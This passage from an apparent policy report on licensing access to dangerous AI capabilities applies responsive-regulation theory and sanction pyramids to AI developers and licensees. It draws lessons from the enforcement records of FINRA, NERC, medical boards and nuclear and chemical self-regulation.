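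In a few cases, even the vaguest summary might expose an informant. The body should then be able to refuse a first-time applicant without giving a summary, provided that the cleared advocate has challenged the evidence and a judge has read it. Someone who already holds a licence has more to lose and should get at least a summary before losing it permanently.

Appeals need not take much staff time. In the earlier example, the body refused 500 honest applicants and 8 malicious ones. If half of each group appealed and each case took four hours, appeals would take about 1,000 hours, compared with 10,000 for the original checks. If reviewers corrected 60 percent of the wrongful refusals and admitted 10 percent of the malicious applicants, they would let in 150 honest people and an average of 0.4 malicious ones. These success rates are invented and the result depends heavily on them, but honest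 people so outnumber malicious ones among the refused that even a mediocre appeals process would mostly admit honest people. Providing an advocate in five secret-evidence cases a year, at 40 hours each, would add only 200 hours.

Provisional access during an appeal needs tighter limits. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court expected that if benefits continued until a hearing, most people would ask for one. Similarly, if filing an appeal unlocked a restricted capability, malicious applicants would file. The testers should automatically get the lower, defensive tier if they qualify for it. If the only doubt concerned their paperwork, an official could also let them use the stronger model on the three hospitals' networks, inside a workspace the developer monitors. They would have to wait if the doubt concerned their honesty. In biology, where a single answer can be enough to do harm, officials should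 almost never grant provisional access to the highest tier.

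## Enforced self-regulation and the escalating pyramid of sanctions

Some people who pass the vetting will misuse a model, and some developers will vet carelessly. A licensing body has to decide how severely to respond, and it should treat a firm that misread a rule differently from one that is cheating. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite began writing about this problem in the early 1980s. He first proposed a way to divide the work of regulation between companies and the state. Later, he and the legal scholar Ian Ayres proposed a way to decide when to persuade and when to punish.

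### Companies that write their own rules

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite 1982) describes a system in which each company writes its own rules on, say, mine safety or accounting. Citizens' groups can comment on the rules before a government agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company then polices itself through an internal compliance group, while government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. If managers overrule the head of compliance, the head must report this to the agency or face prosecution.

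Braithwaite argues mainly that governments can never afford enough inspectors. In 1968 FINRA's predecessor inspected 45 percent of its members, while in 1969 the SEC inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers who were not members. Company inspectors can also be more thorough. At one drug company's Australian plant, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year, and staff knew when to expect the visit. A quality manager at another site slipped understrength samples into the testing line to see whether his laboratory staff would report them.

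Under this model, each AI developer would write its own vetting rules, the licensing body would approve them, and the developer's staff would continue to decide applications. OpenAI and Anthropic already have criteria and reviewers, so they could start quickly. The body could test developers by sending in invented applicants with forged credentials, much as the quality manager tested his laboratory. Approving the rules need not take long. Braithwaite reports that US mine regulators spent up to 30 working days on an innovative safety plan and far less on a routine one. At that rate, reviewing innovative plans from a dozen developers would take up to 360 working days, less than two people's work for a year.

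Braithwaite admits that the arrangement has a serious weakness. Company lawyers will study the rules more closely than any official does, and will slip in provisions whose effect the agency misses. He has no real answer except that businesses find ways around every kind of regulation, and that short rules written for one company may be harder to evade than long ones written for everybody. He also thinks that some limits, such as the maximum level of coal dust in a mine, should be national and non-negotiable.

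Separate vetting would also bring back the problem of applicants trying one developer after another. Enforced self-regulation is therefore reasonable for lower tiers of access, where a mistake does limited harm, provided every developer uses the same list of disqualified users. For the most dangerous capabilities, the licensing body should do the vetting itself.

### Why regulators should start by asking

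In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that a regulator should normally try persuasion before punishment. Persuasion takes fewer resources, whereas a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also insults people who meant to comply, and they may stop trying or start looking for loopholes. Inspectors who arrive as friendly advisers also hear about more breaches. Braithwaite often saw a safety manager take an inspector aside and ask for an order to fix something that head office had refused to pay for.

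Some companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked at the US price control office during the Second World War and concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the dishonest 5 percent faced a believable threat of punishment. These figures are one official's impressions rather than measurements, but they explain why Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to use both persuasion and punishment.

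They also draw on game theory, using a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. The agency can be flexible or insist on every detail of the rules, and the firm can cooperate or evade. For each combination of choices, the example gives the tons of sulphur kept out of the air and the firm's costs.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
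| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If they meet only once, each side does better by being uncooperative, whatever the other does. The result, 75 tons and $3 million, is worse for both than cooperation. If they meet repeatedly, the agency can play "tit for tat": it is flexible until the firm evades, strict in the next round, and flexible again once the firm cooperates. With these costs, evasion saves the firm $1 million now but costs it more later, so cooperation is cheaper as long as the firm gives next year's costs more than half the weight of this year's.

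### Why asking needs a threat behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options as a pyramid. In their example, most cases end at the broad base, with persuasion. If that fails, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a civil fine, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. They argue that regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks", because a company that knows it could eventually lose its licence has a reason to cooperate early.

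The middle steps matter as much as the top. A regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. An AI body that could only expel a developer would be in the same position, since expulsion would also cut off the hospitals and laboratories that rely on the developer's models. Small penalties alone also work badly. Ayres and Braithwaite criticize the US workplace safety agency for constantly imposing petty fines with no serious sanction behind them, which annoyed companies without frightening them.

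They apply the same reasoning to whole industries. A government can begin with self-regulation, move to enforced self-regulation if companies abuse its trust, and then to direct regulation, with punishment at first discretionary and finally mandatory. For access to AI, the first stage would resemble SAFA, the planned voluntary body. If that failed, Congress could make developers' vetting rules legally binding, then hand the vetting to a licensing body or an agency. The threat of the later stages might keep developers honest in the first, if they believed Congress would act.

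Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, later qualified the claim that severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid push cases down to the base, because violence at the top can be counterproductive. Cutting off a software account is not violent, but a sanction that looks brutal or arbitrary could still turn security researchers against the self-regulatory organization.

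### What the studies found

Much of the original evidence comes from fieldwork by Braithwaite and his colleagues in nursing homes in Australia and the United States. They interviewed managers, sat in on meetings and followed inspectors on their rounds. Profit-making homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted. Their managers explained that the law required the improvements or that the residents needed them, though managers at other homes cared about little except money.

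The fieldwork shows that both kinds of motive exist, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge it does not show how common each is. Managers also knew people were watching them. An Australian inspection team might check on promised changes for a month or two and then stay away for a year or more, so a promise made in front of an inspector is weak evidence of what happened later.

Survey research gives the theory only modest support. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker asked businesses how they and an enforcement agency had reacted to each other during an investigation. They found little tit for tat in practice. Where it did occur, there was a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour and none that it improved their attitudes. A more conciliatory style, modelled on restorative justice, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour.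 An AI body that cared mainly about whether licensees kept their logins safe would have to take seriously the possibility that conciliation may make licensees friendlier without making them safer.

In a study of Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that companies managed compliance better, and had a more favorable view of it, when they saw the regulator as both strong and fair. Fear alone had some effect on how they managed compliance. But only a minority of businesses saw the regulator as responsive, so a regulatory body can formally adopt the theory of responsive regulation without companies noticing.

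*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines whether companies keep their promises to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. The plants differed in many ways, so some of the difference may have other causes, but the results suggest that a body overseeing AI developers should watch all of them closely without threatening them at every meeting, and should not accept a new promise from a developer that has already broken several.

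Whether escalation works may also depend on what licensees think is right. The 2019 article *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* proposes that escalation is more likely to succeed if the regulator can align the law with local morality. This is a hypothesis, but a plausible one for AI. Many security researchers consider it normal to share a useful exploit with a colleague, and if the body treats this as theft without explaining why, they may only learn to hide it.

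Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that a regulator has to respond to much more than a company's attitude. It must also consider how people in the company work and think, the institutions around the regulator, how well the regulatory scheme is performing, and how different tools interact, all of which can change. Baldwin and Black also count detecting breaches and assessing results as part of enforcement.

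This criticism is convincing, and an AI body would face the problem with tools early on. A query works only if the licensee answers frankly, but once the licensee thinks it could be prosecuted, its lawyers will tell it to say as little as possible. The body could promise not to pass on answers to a first query unless they revealed a serious crime. Detection is a bigger problem, because a pyramid is useful only after someone has noticed a breach, and UK Biobank learned from a stranger's email that its data were for sale.

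### Giving outsiders a seat

Inspectors need to know companies well to persuade them, but that familiarity can also corrupt the inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies when they oversaw only a few, all in the same industry, and when the same inspectors kept visiting them and many of those inspectors had worked in the industry. An AI body with a dozen members would probably meet all these conditions. Agencies usually guard against corruption by rotating inspectors, but this also breaks up the relationships that make persuasion work.

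Their alternative is "tripartism", in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in its negotiations with the company, and has the same right to sue or prosecute. If the regulator is too lenient, the group can object or bring a case itself. Ayres and Braithwaite point to workplace safety law in most Australian states, which gave elected union representatives roughly these powers. On his website, in *responsive regulation*, Braithwaite goes further, arguing that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

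The group could be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for the seat. They prefer one group at a time because negotiations with many parties tend to stall. But an AI body would need at least two groups. A biosecurity group would notice if the body approved people carelessly but might not object if it refused too many, while a researchers' association would have the opposite bias.

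Sharing all the information would be harder than in a factory because the files would contain licensees' unpublished research and sometimes the dangerous answers themselves. Each group could send one representative with a security clearance to read them, while its other members saw only approval rates, penalties and the results of the test applications. Those members would find it harder to tell whether the developers had won their representative over, so they should be able to replace that person every year or two. If the representative thought the body was ignoring a breach, the group could take the matter to the supervising agency and then to a court.

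### Two pyramids for an AI body

A licensing body would need one set of steps for developers and another for licensees.

| Step | Developer whose vetting rules are lax | Licensee who breaks conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Explain the weak results and propose better rules | Explain the unusual activity |
| Closer logging | Report every approval, so that the body can recheck a sample | Use the model with fuller logs, which a person reads every week |
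| Suspension | Stop approving new users | Lose access during an investigation |
| Revocation | Lose the right to vet; existing users reapply to the body | Lose the licence at every developer |
| Referral for prosecution | For hiding breaches or knowingly supplying unlicensed users | For crimes committed with the model or lies told to get access |

Suppose the body sends a developer 20 fake applicants, and the developer approves 9. Its rules require a letter from an employer, and its reviewers collected every letter but never called anyone to verify them. The developer followed rules that the body had approved, so it has not broken the law. The body therefore has to start with a query. It also needs the power to withdraw its approval of the rules, because otherwise a developer could use them as a defense indefinitely.

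If the developer agrees to make the calls, the case can end there. If it delays, the body can demand a report on every approval. These reports cost the developer money and show the body whether the problem is getting worse. Suspension would stop new sales but let existing licensees keep working, so the body could use it without shutting down a hospital's defences. A developer that still refused would lose the right to vet anyone, and could keep selling the capability only to people the body had approved.

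As an example of sanctions against a licensee, suppose the two penetration testers from the earlier example have a trial licence limited to three hospitals, and the logs show them probing a clinic's network. The self-regulatory body may only need to ask them why, because one of the hospitals might have bought the clinic and agreed to the test. If they had been careless, the body could let them continue with closer logging. If they could not name anyone who had given permission, it should suspend them and call the clinic. Revoking their licence would normally have to wait for the supervising agency's review.

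Ayres and Braithwaite put prosecution below the loss of a licence, but a self-regulatory body for AI should reverse the order. Closing a factory is slow and puts people out of work, whereas a developer can cut off a user within minutes. Prosecution depends on the police and the courts, and the body can only send them the evidence. It should do this at once if it suspects a serious crime, even if it has not yet used all the lower sanctions.

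### When honesty pays

A licensee who cares only about money will comply when

g < p(s + dV/(1 − d))

Here g is the gain from a breach, p is the chance of detection, s is the penalty, and V is the value of access in each period. The weight d, between 0 and 1, is how much the licensee values the next period compared with this one. We assume detection ends access permanently, so a licensee who gets caught loses dV next period, d²V in the one after, and so on, for a total of dV/(1 − d).

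Let p be 0.1, s be $50,000, V be $20,000 and d be 0.9. Future access is then worth $180,000, and the licensee expects a breach to cost 0.1 × ($50,000 + $180,000), or $23,000. A regular user will therefore resist any gain below $23,000. An attacker who wants the model for one job has no future access to lose, and will resist only gains below 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000.

| Change | Regular user deterred below | One-time attacker deterred below |
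|---|---|---|
| None | $23,000 | $5,000 |
| No power to fine | $18,000 | $0 |
| Double the fine | $28,000 | $10,000 |
| Triple the chance of detection | $69,000 | $15,000 |
| Suspend for one period instead of revoking | $6,800 | $5,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that raising the chance of detection deters users more than raising fines, because that chance multiplies everything a user stands to lose. They also show why a common licence deters better than separate ones, since a user who loses it loses access everywhere.

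The calculation also shows a drawback of starting with persuasion. If the first detected breach brings only a query, a calculating user has nothing to fear until then. With a 10 percent chance of detection each time, such a user would commit ten breaches on average, including the detected one. Ayres and Braithwaite would reply that most people do not think this way, and for minor breaches they are probably right that treating everyone as a cheat would do more harm.

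### When the first breach is the catastrophe

The formula doesn't include harm to the public. A breach that earns the user $30,000 is equally tempting whether it exposes billing records or helps start an epidemic. To deter a one-time attacker who stands to gain $1 million, with the same 10% chance of detection, the body would need a fine of $10 million. Few attackers could pay that, and many would avoid it by being abroad. Someone who wants to cause the harm for its own sake may not care about any penalty.

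Ayres and Braithwaite recognize part of this problem. They accept that persuasion fails with someone who deals with the regulator only once, like a smuggler passing through a foreign country. When people act irrationally, or their crimes are too profitable to deter, they would have the regulator switch from deterrence to taking away the ability to offend, for example by revoking a licence. But a regulator usually identifies such people by an earlier offence. If the first offence is releasing an engineered virus, revoking the licence afterwards does not protect anyone from that virus.

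One reply is that the body does not have to start at the bottom of the pyramid. This is consistent with the theory, since Ayres and Braithwaite allow that a state may be able to punish the most serious offences automatically. Starting higher also helps when there are warning signs, such as a licensee switching off the required logging, sharing a login, or asking about a pathogen unrelated to the approved project. The body could treat each of these as a serious breach in itself and suspend access before investigating.

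How much suspensions would harm honest users depends mostly on how quickly the body clears them. Suppose 2,000 people hold the highest tier of licence and monitoring wrongly flags 1 percent of them each month. The body would suspend about 240 honest users a year. If it cleared each of them in two days, they would lose 480 days in total. If it took three weeks, they would lose about 5,000, and laboratories would look for ways to keep their work out of the logs.

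Starting higher can also discourage licensees from owning up. Suppose a licensee with the figures above discovers that someone has stolen a login. Hiding the theft has an expected cost of $23,000. Reporting it costs $18,000 if the penalty is a one-period suspension and no fine, so the licensee will report it. A two-period suspension would cost about $34,000, and a licensee that thought only of money would keep quiet while the thief went on using the model. The body should cut off the stolen login immediately but give a licensee that reports the theft a new one within days.

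Even the quickest suspension comes too late if a single answer contains everything the user needs, as it might in biology. So for a small number of biological questions, the developer would have to withhold the answer until a second qualified person had checked the request. Licensees would find this slow, and the body would need biologists on duty at all hours.

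## How well existing bodies have disciplined their own

Sanctions work only if a body is willing to use them against its own members. People usually judge this by counting penalties, but a low count can mean either that members behave well or that nobody is looking hard for misconduct. The more useful studies follow people or factories for years to see what they do after joining a scheme or being caught breaking the rules.

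### FINRA's shrinking numbers

FINRA barred 187 people and expelled one firm in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It used to bar and expel far more people and firms. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) gives yearly averages for FINRA and its predecessors from 2004 to 2008. The 2025 figure for fines comes from FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

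| | Yearly average, 2004–2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 21 | 1 |
| People barred | 433 | 187 |
| People suspended | 396 | 235 |
| Fines | $97.4 million | $74.2 million |
| Restitution to customers | $105 million | $17.1 million |

The industry's shrinking explains only a small part of the fall in FINRA's bars and expulsions. Bars fell from about 0.65 per 1,000 people in the earlier period to 0.30 in 2025, and expulsions fell from about 4 per 1,000 firms to 0.3.

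The fall in FINRA's enforcement cases may mean that brokers are behaving better, or that a rising stock market is hiding their faults, since customers who are making money complain less. FINRA also reports that it has expanded a programme that lets firms fix potentially widespread problems informally before a formal review. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* describes this as putting remediation before punishment in less severe cases, which is what Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend. But a weak regulator would also bring fewer cases. *FINRA settled actions for MSRB rule violations in 2026 so far down* (O'Donnell, 2026) quotes a law professor who could not tell whether a drop in municipal bond cases was a statistical blip or a sign of a "meeker, milder FINRA".

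Even FINRA's bars on brokers are hard to interpret. Tierney (2024) found that FINRA imposes most of them in quick, informal proceedings, for reasons such as ignoring its requests for information, rather than after proving misconduct in a disciplinary case. Some of those brokers presumably had something to hide. An AI licensing body could use the same power against licensees who won't explain odd activity in the logs, since they are a risk even if no one can prove what happened.

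### Brokers with a record

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) studied the records of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of FINRA's 23 categories of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7 percent of advisers had such a record, and between a quarter and a third of those had more than one offence. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new offence.

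Employers were fairly strict. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct had lost their jobs by the following year, compared with a normal turnover of 19 percent. But 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, so only about 28 percent of offenders were out of the industry for at least a year. The firms that hired them tended to already employ more advisers with records of misconduct, and were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct.

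These patterns in the data show that FINRA's public register has not been enough to keep repeat offenders away from customers, though they do not prove that lenient firms cause misconduct. An AI body's shared list of disqualified users would therefore have to name individuals as well as organizations. Otherwise, a researcher fired for misusing a model could move to another licensed laboratory.

### Erasing complaints

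A broker can ask an arbitrator to delete a customer's complaint from the register. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2020) found 6,660 such requests from 2007 to 2016. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of those they decided on the merits. Brokers who had complaints deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If the deleted complaints had been false, these brokers should have behaved at least as well as others.

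That comparison alone does not show that deletion does harm, because brokers who attract complaints may simply be worse brokers. But FINRA uses a computer to draw a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and some lists contain more lenient people than others. Brokers who by chance got lenient lists were more likely to win, so Honigsberg and Jacob could estimate the effect of deletion itself by comparing brokers whose lists differed.

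Brokers who got a complaint deleted because they drew a lenient list of arbitrators later had about 0.31 more years with new allegations than brokers who lost. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm. One likely reason is that FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, and a deletion resets the count. The estimate applies only to borderline cases, where the choice of arbitrator decided the outcome, so it does not show that clearing a plainly innocent broker makes that broker behave worse. A good part of the increase in allegations also came from complaints that were themselves later deleted at the brokers' request.

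FINRA tightened its procedure for erasing complaints from brokers' records in 2023, and many requests now need the unanimous agreement of three specially trained arbitrators. An AI body could avoid much of the problem by never erasing anything. If a reviewer found that an accusation against a licensee was false, the body could add that finding to the file and hide both the accusation and the finding from developers. Its own reviewers could still see whether the same person's record kept needing corrections.

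FINRA has sometimes pushed bad brokers out, only for them to keep working in another part of finance. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*, studied rules that FINRA proposed in 2018 and 2019 to make high-risk brokers leave. The proposals led thousands to leave, but most of them stayed in financial services, and 98 percent are now registered to sell insurance, which state regulators oversee. More generally, people who had committed misconduct as brokers continued to commit it at high rates in insurance.

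### Two frauds that the inspectors missed

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud ran for decades and cost investors an estimated $64 billion. His firm belonged to FINRA, and both FINRA and the SEC examined it before he confessed in December 2008.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found that the SEC had received detailed complaints that should have led to a thorough investigation at several points from 1992 onwards. The staff had done the job badly, but the report found no evidence that senior officials had interfered or that anyone at the SEC had an improper connection with Madoff that influenced the work.

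The SEC Office of Inspector General's follow-up audit, *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), explains how SEC examiners missed Madoff's fraud. Madoff's customers received statements listing trades he had never made. The examiners did not understand how his firm settled its trades, and they never obtained trading records from an independent source to compare with the statements. The Inspector General's consultants later made that comparison and found that the volumes did not match. One team avoided contacting the funds that invested with Madoff because it thought it might be sued.

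FINRA had less evidence of Madoff's fraud than the SEC did. Bowsher and colleagues, all public members of FINRA's board, found no sign that whistleblowers had contacted FINRA about the scheme or that the SEC had shared its own suspicions. Madoff ran the fraud from a separate floor and told FINRA that he had no customer accounts. In 2006 the SEC made him register as an investment adviser, a business that FINRA does not regulate. The registration contradicted what he was telling FINRA. It was in a database that FINRA operated for the SEC, but FINRA's examiners had no direct access to it.

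Allen Stanford's firm sold certificates of deposit from an offshore bank with improbably high and steady returns. In July 2005 an SEC office sent FINRA's predecessor a five-page letter explaining why the certificates might be a fraud. The predecessor's Dallas staff cut their investigation short because they doubted that the certificates were legally securities, and fined the firm $10,000 for its advertising. FINRA did not open a fraud investigation until January 2008, and its Dallas office did not show the letter to senior management in Washington until December 2008. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and $7.2 billion when the SEC closed the scheme in February 2009.

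The supervising agency, which supporters of an AI SRO count as a second line of defence, adds little if it depends on the same records as the SRO. Suppose each has an even chance of catching a cheating developer. If they work independently, both will miss the cheating a quarter of the time. If both read logs the developer has doctored in the same way, the agency may find nothing that the SRO did not, and both could miss the cheating nearly half the time. Bowsher and colleagues told FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance" on what firms told it and to check the firms' data against information from banks and auditors.

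### The power grid before and after 2003

When much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power on 14 August 2003, NERC's standards were still voluntary and it could not fine anyone for breaching them. The first lines to fail belonged to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The Washington Times (2004) reported that investigators linked at least seven breaches of NERC's rules to the blackout, and that shutting off 200 megawatts of demand an hour earlier might have kept the blackout from spreading.

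The companies had received advice before the 2003 blackout. *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (ACHR News, 2004) reports that the official US and Canadian investigation found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts. The investigators asked for compulsory standards and for funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversaw. Congress provided for compulsory standards in 2005.

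NERC's largest penalties since then have been large by the standards of self-regulation. Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before. In 2019 a group of companies that the press identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay $10 million for 127 breaches of the security standards, or about $79,000 each, a small fraction of the legal maximum. Many penalties are much lower. In January 2025, according to RTO Insider, FERC let stand a $150,000 penalty for misstated equipment ratings.

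Companies report most violations themselves, so the totals are difficult to interpret. In 2025 five security standards together accounted for more than 800 reports, while the most-reported operating standard accounted for 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*. Power companies may be careless about security, or they may be unusually careful to report security violations. NERC (2025) proposed measures of its own enforcement to FERC, such as how many cases it processes compared with how many arrive. These would reveal a backlog but not whether the grid was any safer.

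The absence of another blackout on that scale does not prove that compulsory standards have worked, either. Blackouts that cut off 30 million people or more happened twice in the four decades up to 2003. At that rate, there would be a roughly 30 percent chance of having none in the 23 years since, even if the standards had achieved nothing.

A better test is a danger that NERC left to voluntary guidance after 2005. In February 2011 cold weather shut down power plants in Texas, and federal and NERC staff recommended ways to protect them. No standard required these measures, and many owners did not take them. In February 2021 a worse freeze shut down plants across the state again. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. NERC and FERC then made protection against cold compulsory. The storm was exceptional, so nobody can say how much a standard would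 have helped, but many owners had ignored this kind of advice for ten years while following NERC's binding rules or paying fines for breaking them.

### Doctors, and an appeal against leniency

US medical boards all license the same profession, so comparing them should show how much discipline depends on the board. Harris and Byhoff, in a 2017 article in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, used national records from 2010 to 2014 and adjusted for differences between the states. The boards took between 0.64 and 2.71 major disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors a year, with a median of about 1.5. Doctors in one state are unlikely to be four times as dangerous as doctors in another, so at least part of the variation probably comes from the boards.

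Money and independence seem to partly explain why some state medical boards discipline doctors more often than others. Law and Hansen (2010) compared boards between 1993 and 2003 and found higher rates of discipline at those with more staff and at those organizationally separate from the rest of state government. They could not rule out every other difference between the boards as the cause.

A high rate of discipline might be excessive, so it helps to look at doctors whom someone else has already judged unsafe. Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticized the boards, identified 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their right to practise there between 1990 and 2009. State boards had taken no action against 55 percent of them. Some of the hospitals may have been wrong, and some disputes may have been about money or personalities, but colleagues rarely remove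 a doctor on a whim, so the boards missed or tolerated many doctors whom hospitals had found deficient.

Britain has a remedy for excessive leniency that American boards mostly lack. The Professional Standards Authority oversees the bodies that regulate doctors, nurses and other health professionals. It reads the final decisions of their disciplinary panels and can ask a court to overturn any that it thinks do too little to protect the public. In a 2004 case about a doctor named Ruscillo, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the Authority's predecessor could challenge even an acquittal.

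The Authority uses its power to challenge lenient panel decisions sparingly, typically in a couple of dozen cases a year or fewer, and wins or settles most of them. This success rate suggests that it picks strong cases, but does not show how many lenient decisions remain or whether patients are safer as a result. The power does not cover cases that a regulator's staff close before they reach a panel by agreement with the professional, so a regulator can put a case beyond the Authority's reach by settling it.

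The agency supervising an AI licensing body would need a similar power, because successful applicants do not appeal. It could review a sample of approvals and of breach cases that ended with a warning, and appeal the decisions it thought too lenient. It should also be able to challenge settlements, because otherwise the body would have a reason to settle every case.

### Nuclear plants

Neither of the next two programmes is a supervised SRO, but they are the standard examples of industry self-regulation at its best and worst.

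US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, who include staff on loan from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years for about two weeks. The Institute grades each plant and keeps the grade from the public, but the utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting. The utilities' mutual insurer charges more to insure a badly graded plant.

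The classic account is the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the nuclear industry's belief that a second serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, which gave each company a reason to care how the others ran their plants. American utilities also had little reason to hide good methods from one another, since most had local monopolies and did not compete for customers.

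Peer pressure was not always enough. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute took its case to the company's board, in scathing terms, only after the shutdown, and the company's top two executives left. Rees concluded that the Institute depended on the backing of a government regulator with powers it lacked.

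US plants produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90 percent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is unclear how much of this improvement the Institute caused. The Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and many plants were later sold to companies that specialized in running them. Davis and Wolfram (2012) estimated that deregulation and consolidation alone raised plants' operating performance by about 10 percent. Every US plant belonged to the Institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

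In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Both the Institute and the Commission had missed the damage. FirstEnergy owned the plant, and its power lines started the blackout the following year.

### Chemical plants

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members of the main trade association had to promise to follow codes on pollution, safety and other subjects. For years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not expel companies that broke the codes.

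King and Lenox (2000) compared the factories of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that US factories have to report, adjusted for size and type of business. Members' factories started out dirtier and improved more slowly than non-members' during the programme. One explanation is that dirty companies joined to improve their image and then relied on other members to make the improvements.

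That study could not fully separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to do so with statistical methods that account for companies choosing whether to join, and their result was worse for the programme. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion paper, however, they found that membership reduced accidents by 69 percent.

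The two results fit together if companies follow a voluntary code when it serves their own interests. An explosion kills a company's workers and closes its plant, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. This explanation is an interpretation, and the researchers' methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test, but the explanation bears on AI. A developer has its own reasons to prevent a spectacular attack that investigators would trace to its model. It has much less reason to worry about a licensee who shares a login, or about fraud that victims never connect with AI.

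Sanctions also affect who joins. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that those without explicit penalties tended to attract the more polluting companies. A forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules attracted cleaner ones. The chemical association later made its members hire outside auditors.

### What strong enforcement seems to need

Mitch and colleagues examined seven US schemes for enforcing security standards and concluded that the effective ones had capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and real penalties. They rated a voluntary industry scheme for AI developers medium-low on both security and likely compliance. They based these judgements on case studies and interviews, and the quality of the evidence varies a good deal from one condition to another.

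| Condition | What supports it | Would an AI body have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Members lose something if they cheat | Statistical studies of Responsible Care, and the grid before and after 2005; no experiment | Only with a statute, or with contracts that developers cannot easily leave |
| Old offences stay on record | Causal evidence from brokers, for borderline cases | Yes, if all developers share one record |
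| Exclusion covers neighbouring markets | Causal evidence that FINRA's proposals drove brokers out; the later misconduct is a correlation | Partly, since a banned user may find another model |
| Inspectors use outside data | Inference from Madoff and Stanford, plus the consultants' reconstruction | Yes, but it has to build the sources |
| One member's failure hurts the rest | Inference from nuclear power and chemical accidents | Partly |
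| A public regulator can step in | Inference from Peach Bottom, with Madoff as a warning | Not until Congress gives an agency the power |
| An outsider can appeal leniency | A working example in Britain, with no measured effect on safety | Yes, if the law provides for it |

The comparison with the nuclear industry holds only in part. If a licensee used a model to start an epidemic, governments might well shut down every developer's restricted capabilities, so each company has a stake in how well the others vet their licensees. But the companies also compete hard for the same customers. When Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, its rivals kept selling. A developer that learns of a competitor's lax vetting could gain more by keeping quiet and waiting for the scandal than by helping to fix the problem. Few developers would want a rival's engineers in the building for two weeks either,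 so the body would need its own inspectors.

Inspection grades that affect insurance are easier to copy. If the law required every developer that sells a restricted capability to insure itself against harm by its licensees, and insurers could see the self-regulatory body's inspection results, developers with lax vetting would pay more for insurance before anything went wrong. But insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened, and would probably cap their payouts. Nuclear insurers faced the same problem, and since 1957 US law has limited the industry's liability for an accident.

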